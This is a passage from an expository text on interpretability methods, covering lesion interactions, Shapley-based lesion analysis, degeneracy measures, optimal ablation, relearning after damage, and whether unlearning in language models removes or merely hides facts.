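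Sparse autoencoders do not establish which directions are the right ones to remove. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examined how one of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads represents the order of the names in a sentence. This property has only two values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more features, most of them active on different sentences. Removing one of these features would affect few sentences and make the property look distributed, even though removing one direction for the whole property could make it look localized. *C²R* (2026) attributes such splitting to the autoencoders' training, which rewards using few features on each example but does not require consistency across examples.

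Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, related networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer. Many transcoder features tracked a single unit in that layer, and the rest varied with the random starting point of training. If a feature appears in only one of several equally good dictionaries, there is reason to doubt that it is a natural part of the model.

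### Store or channel

Directional ablation changes a network's activity but not its weights, so it deletes no stored knowledge. In the 1,000-input memory, recall of the missing item returns as soon as we stop the ablation. To delete the item, we would have to subtract its contribution from each weight. Both operations cause a sharp and specific loss, so we cannot distinguish them by testing recall alone.

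The sentiment direction seems to act more as a channel for information than as a store of it. A model needs to know that "horrible" is a negative word and to carry the review's overall sentiment to the position where it answers. Tigges and colleagues found that some of this sentiment passes through punctuation. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the loss from removing it everywhere. Since commas don't store the meaning of "horrible", the removal probably interrupted the transfer of sentiment rather than erasing the model's knowledge of the word.

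They examined this route more closely using short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Changing the information at the commas after these statements reduced the logit margin by 37%, compared with 38% for the preceding words. In versions with full stops, changing the punctuation had 0.29 times the effect of changing the words when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 irrelevant tokens. We would expect this if the model summarises each statement at the punctuation mark and uses that summary later.

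The language features are probably signals as well. Deng and colleagues found that a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly when it followed Spanish text, so the feature was tracking the language of the passage as well as that of the word. Wong and colleagues also made models translate into a chosen language by adding that language's features to the models' activity. A direction contributes only one number at each position, which is enough to indicate that the next word should be French but not to store a French vocabulary. Similarly, the one or two units that carried about half of the preference for true or false in Ahmad and colleagues' models could not have stored all the facts behind those verdicts.

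An experimenter could look for where information is stored by damaging the weights that write to a feature direction, such as the one for sentiment. Suppose the damage makes a model misjudge reviews that contain "horrible". The experimenter would then set the sentiment direction to the value it had in the intact model. If this restores the right answer, the later layers can still use the sentiment value, and the damage must have affected how the model computes it. If the answer stays wrong, the damage also affected something that the direction does not carry.

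## Tests that separate shared storage from spare copies

Experimenters cannot distinguish shared storage from spare copies using a single curve of performance against damage. They learn more by removing parts in combination, choosing replacement values carefully, retraining a damaged network on some of its items, or measuring the harm to each item separately.

### Removing two parts together

The simplest of these tests compares the loss from removing two parts together with the losses from removing each alone:

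interaction = loss without both − loss without *a* − loss without *b*.

Suppose that removing both parts always lowers the score by 1:

| Organisation | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two backups | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two parts that are both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two independent halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction suggests that each part compensates when the other is removed. In GPT-2 Small, for example, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the damage of their separate effects. But a positive interaction can also occur when one part opposes another.

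A negative interaction is just as ambiguous, because both parts can be needed whether they continually adjust each other or are just successive steps in a chain. If one part identifies the country in a question and the next recalls its capital, removing either prevents a correct answer, and the interaction is −1. Each part still has a separate function, so the result is not evidence of an integrated system in the strict sense.

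The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a rat makes 100 errors in a maze, and lesioning either of two brain areas doubles that number while lesioning both quadruples it. Each lesion adds 100 errors and the two together add 300, so the interaction is +100 and the areas look like backups for each other. If we count doublings instead, each lesion adds one and the two together add two, so the interaction is zero. In a transformer, the logit margin is a reasonable scale because components add their outputs to the residual stream, although normalization makes the sum inexact.

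Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. With three copies of a part, removing any one or two causes no loss, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Gong and colleagues define interactions for groups of any size. For three parts, we take the loss from removing all three, subtract the loss from removing each pair, and add back the loss from removing each single part, which gives +1 here. The four critical neurons of Llama-3.2-1B would need a test of all four, since removing any three did little harm.

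Testing every combination of heads soon requires too many ablations. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues proved that conditional co-ablation avoids most of this work. When a chosen group of heads is removed, the change in another head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with members of that group, including interactions that involve three or more heads. The experimenter still has to know which group to remove, and positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum.

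### Averages over many lesions

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced the lesion analysis that Fakhar and Hilgetag later applied to their game-playing network. It gives each part a Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing that part over every order of removal. Backups therefore get credit, but the value does not show why a part matters. Every part in the table above has a Shapley value of 0.5. Removing a needed part causes a loss of 1 if it goes first and 0 if it goes second, removing a backup causes a loss of 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, and removing an independent half causes a loss of 0.5 either way. A second calculation separates these cases by taking the Shapley value of two parts treated as one and subtracting the value that each has when the other is missing.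 This calculation uses contributions instead of losses, so its sign is the reverse of the one above. Two backups score −1 and two needed parts score +1.

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of deleted genes and used a statistical model to predict the rest. They then reduced the results to a short formula for survival, as a share of normal:

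RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1).

Each gene counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is deleted. The fifth gene contributed too little to appear. Without RAD18, survival is zero. With RAD18 present, survival is 39% without REV3, 53% without RAD24 and 12% without both. The losses are 0.61, 0.47 and 0.88, and the interaction by the loss formula is −0.20. REV3 and RAD24 together add more to survival than the sum of what each adds alone, so they are not spare copies of each other.

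RAD24 and ELG1 still helped when REV3 was missing. REV3 makes an enzyme that copies DNA, so Kaufman and colleagues suspected that another such enzyme that the experiment didn't include was doing the copying. This kind of analysis can measure redundancy only among the parts that the experimenters remove.

Kaufman and colleagues also analysed eight pairs of sensory neurons that guide a worm towards chemicals, using 31 of the 256 possible combinations of lesions. The neurons' contributions were more evenly spread for serotonin than for three other chemicals, and they called its processing more distributed. But an even spread shows only that several neurons matter. Those neurons could be backups for each other, links in a chain or independent parts.

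Fakhar and Hilgetag used pairwise interactions in their network to trace the harm from cutting neuron 0's loop to an input from neuron −4. Without the loop, that input overexcites neuron 0, which makes the player do nothing. Cutting the input as well restores performance. If the loss from cutting the loop alone is 1, the losses from cutting the input alone and from cutting both are 0. The interaction is then −1, the same as for a chain, so experimenters should look at the separate losses as well as the interaction. To cover every pair of connections, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to reduce their sample from 1,000 orders of removal to 100, which made the estimates less certain.

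### Measuring degeneracy

Biologists often distinguish identical spare parts from different parts that can produce the same result, and they call the second arrangement *degeneracy*. In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a way to measure it. They injected random noise into groups of units and calculated the *mutual information* between each group and the network's output, which is the number of bits that the output reveals about the group's activity. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the formula for a network of *n* units:

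degeneracy = Σₖ [average information for groups of *k* units − (*k*/*n*) × information for all *n* units].

Degeneracy is zero when every unit controls its own part of the output, because the information then grows in proportion to the size of the group. It is positive when different units can affect the same part of the output, because small groups then already account for much of the total information.

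Suppose two switches each control their own lamp. Randomly flipping one changes the output by one bit, and randomly flipping both changes it by two. The average for one switch is exactly half the total, so degeneracy is zero. If the switches are instead at either end of a staircase and control the same lamp, randomly flipping either switch, or both, changes the output by one bit, so degeneracy is 1 − ½ = 0.5. This seems right, because someone can still work the lamp if one switch sticks.

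However, the same circuit can indicate whether two sensors disagree. If one sensor sticks, the other cannot replace it and the lamp is often wrong, yet degeneracy is still 0.5. The measure shows only that parts can influence the same output, not that one can replace the other.

The degeneracy measure also has practical problems. Kocaoglu and Alexander tested it on networks of ten units that are either on or off. Cutting connections at first appeared to increase degeneracy, because isolated units stopped changing and the measure counted their constant activity as robustness. The problem disappeared when every unit had a small chance of flipping at random. Some networks also had negative scores for particular group sizes, and negative scores have no clear biological meaning. The amount of computation is a bigger problem, because a network of 100 such units has over 10³⁰ possible states and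 an accurate estimate would have to sample them all. Kocaoglu and Alexander therefore judged the calculation infeasible even for networks of moderate size.

### Choosing the replacement value

In all these tests, an unsuitable replacement for a missing part's output can itself cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish *deletion*, which removes what the output conveyed about the current input, from *spoofing*, which supplies misleading information. With spoofing, later parts respond as if to a different input or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

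Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces the output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent. Deletion is complete because a constant contains no information about the current input, and the search makes spoofing as small as possible. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

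Suppose a part's activity is +3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the rest, and later layers use only its absolute value. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set the activity to 0, a value it never takes, which may do serious harm. Optimal ablation can set it to a constant +3, which does no harm. It therefore correctly gives the part an importance of zero, in the sense that later layers don't use any information from it about the particular input.

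Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance with the other three methods therefore came from the replacement value. The methods also ranked components differently. As a standard, Li and Janson measured the effect of replacing each component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with that standard, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

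Optimal ablation measures the information that a part carries, not whether the model needs the part. Like resample ablation, it would make a massive activation look unimportant. It also doesn't reveal spare copies, because a backup can still compensate when the replacement value is harmless. To detect a spare copy, the experimenter would have to ablate both parts and optimise their replacement constants together.

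### Relearning after damage

Hinton and colleagues described a test that does not require removing parts. They added noise to every connection to or from a middle unit in the 1986 word network, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. When retrained, the network improved much faster than it had after first reaching 64.3% in its original training.

Fast relearning by itself is weak evidence of shared storage. If each word had its own middle unit, moderate noise would leave that unit's weights near their correct values, and a little training could restore them. Relearning speed also depends on how hard something was to learn initially. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a network to stop using some rules of a grammar, then retrained it on the full grammar. After moderate fine-tuning, the network relearned rules at three levels of the grammar faster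 than an untrained network learned them. At the lowest level it was slower, because an untrained network learned those rules almost at once, while the fine-tuned one first had to undo their suppression.

When Hinton and Sejnowski left a few words out of the retraining, errors on those words also fell substantially, although their meanings had no systematic relation to those of the retrained words. Hinton and colleagues called this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations.

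An example with three weights shows how it works. The network's output for item A is the sum of weights 1 and 2, and its output for item B is the sum of weights 2 and 3. The right answer to both is 2. After damage, we retrain on A alone by changing its two weights equally:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
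| After damage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| After retraining on A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.7 |

Retraining on A halves the error on B because it repairs most of the damage to the weight they share. With other damage, the same step could make B worse. For instance, if only weight 1 had been damaged, retraining would push weight 2 above its correct value. But averaged over random noise, retraining on A reduces the squared error on B by a quarter. If B had its own weights, retraining on A would never change the error on B.

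The size of the recovery depends on how full the network is. In a simple memory with *N* weights leading to each output, retraining on *K* random patterns removes, on average, *K*/*N* of the squared error that noise causes in the others. In the 1,000-input memory, retraining on 50 of the 51 patterns would remove only about 5% of the error on the last one. If the network had learned 501 patterns with a suitable learning rule, retraining on 500 would remove about half. The test therefore works best on heavily loaded networks, which are the least likely to degrade gracefully.

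Recovery can also be absent when storage is fully shared. In the rose and steak network, the sights of the two objects are uncorrelated, so the changes that restore the rose have no net effect on the steak. A clear recovery is therefore stronger evidence for shared storage than a lack of recovery is against it.

### Suppressed facts that return

Researchers have run a similar experiment on language models to test whether *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, really removes that knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, suppressed a set of facts, mainly in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They divided the facts at random into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

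The test used facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning some would not let the model work out the rest. For every unlearning method tested that left the model's other abilities mostly intact, retraining on some of the facts still brought accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure includes correct guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back.

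This looks like the recovery of 1986, but Deeb and Roger conclude that unlearning had hidden most of the facts without removing them. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts in separate units, and unlearning closes a single gate through which all their outputs pass. Retraining on a few facts would open the gate and bring back all 1,000, even though no two facts shared any storage.

Other experiments support this explanation. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements of each. When the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The model often answered with the newest fact instead. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found settings in which fine-tuning on new facts hid old ones and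 later restored them, without any practice on the old facts. Learning the new facts initially shifted the model's activity in a way that also affected old facts, and normalization removed the shift once the model knew the new ones.

Recovery also depends on what the retraining text has in common with the lost facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained models on harmless text after unlearning. Text with sentences of a similar form restored more of the suppressed words than text on the same topic did. After one unlearning procedure, text on the same topic restored none of them, while text of a similar form restored them within a few training steps. This suggests that unlearning had partly suppressed a way of answering, which the retraining then revived.

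The 1986 result is harder to explain this way. The noise changed each connection independently instead of training the network to suppress its answers, and it affected only the connections of the middle units. If each word had its own middle unit, each of those connections would serve only one word, and they would include no common gate for retraining to reopen. One could run a comparable test on a language model by adding independent noise to the weights thought to store a set of facts, then retraining on different fractions of the set. Recovery that grew steadily with the fraction would suggest shared weights, while nearly complete recovery after retraining on a handful of facts would suggest a gate.

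Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birthdays, which are arbitrary pairings like the random word meanings used in 1986. They had to fine-tune the model on these facts before suppressing them, and their results suggest that facts learned this way are harder to recover than those learned in pretraining. The main result therefore may not apply to arbitrary pairings.

### Testing every item

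The most direct test is to remove one small part and measure the effect on every item. The possible designs predict different patterns:

| What the part does | Items harmed | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| Stores one item | One | Complete |
| Is one of two copies of an item | None | None |
| Represents a feature, such as beds | Several related items | Varies |
| Helps to store many items | Many unrelated items | Slight |
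| Supports all recall | All | Severe |

Hinton and colleagues worked out how a unit can serve many unrelated words without confusing them. In their simplified model, each middle unit responds to a set of words and supports every feature that belongs to any of them. A feature becomes active only if all the middle units that respond to the current word support it. If a word activates *u* middle units, each unit serves *w* words, and each feature belongs to a share *p* of all words, the chance of wrongly activating a given feature is

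(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1))^*u*.

With ten units per word, ten words per unit and features that belong to a tenth of all words, the chance is 0.7%. Removing one unit leaves nine for each of the ten words it served, and the chance rises to 1.2% for those words. No word is lost, and other words are unaffected. Hinton and Sejnowski found this pattern when they removed the middle units of their trained network one at a time.

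The lesion has to be small to separate shared storage from spare copies. Suppose one network stores 51 items in 1,000 shared weights, and another gives each item about 20 weights of its own. Removing a random tenth of the weights would weaken the signal for about 92% of the items in the first network and 88% in the second, a difference an experimenter could hardly detect. Removing a single weight would change the signal for all 51 items in the first network but only one in the second.

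Some of those 51 changes would be helpful, because each weight is a sum of contributions from every item, and some items would do better without it. In the shared memory, losing one weight would slightly weaken the signal for about 56% of the items and slightly strengthen it for the other 44%. "Slight harm to many items" is therefore true only on balance, and an experimenter who counts errors would see almost no effect.

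In a language model, comparing logit margins before and after the lesion is better than counting wrong answers, which may only pick out the items with the smallest margins. Because of normalization, a lesion can also change every margin a little even if the lesioned part stored nothing, so the experimenter needs control lesions that change the residual stream's norm by the same amount. If a part seems to help with everything, the experimenter can also replace its activity with the best constant. If all the items return, the network stores them elsewhere.
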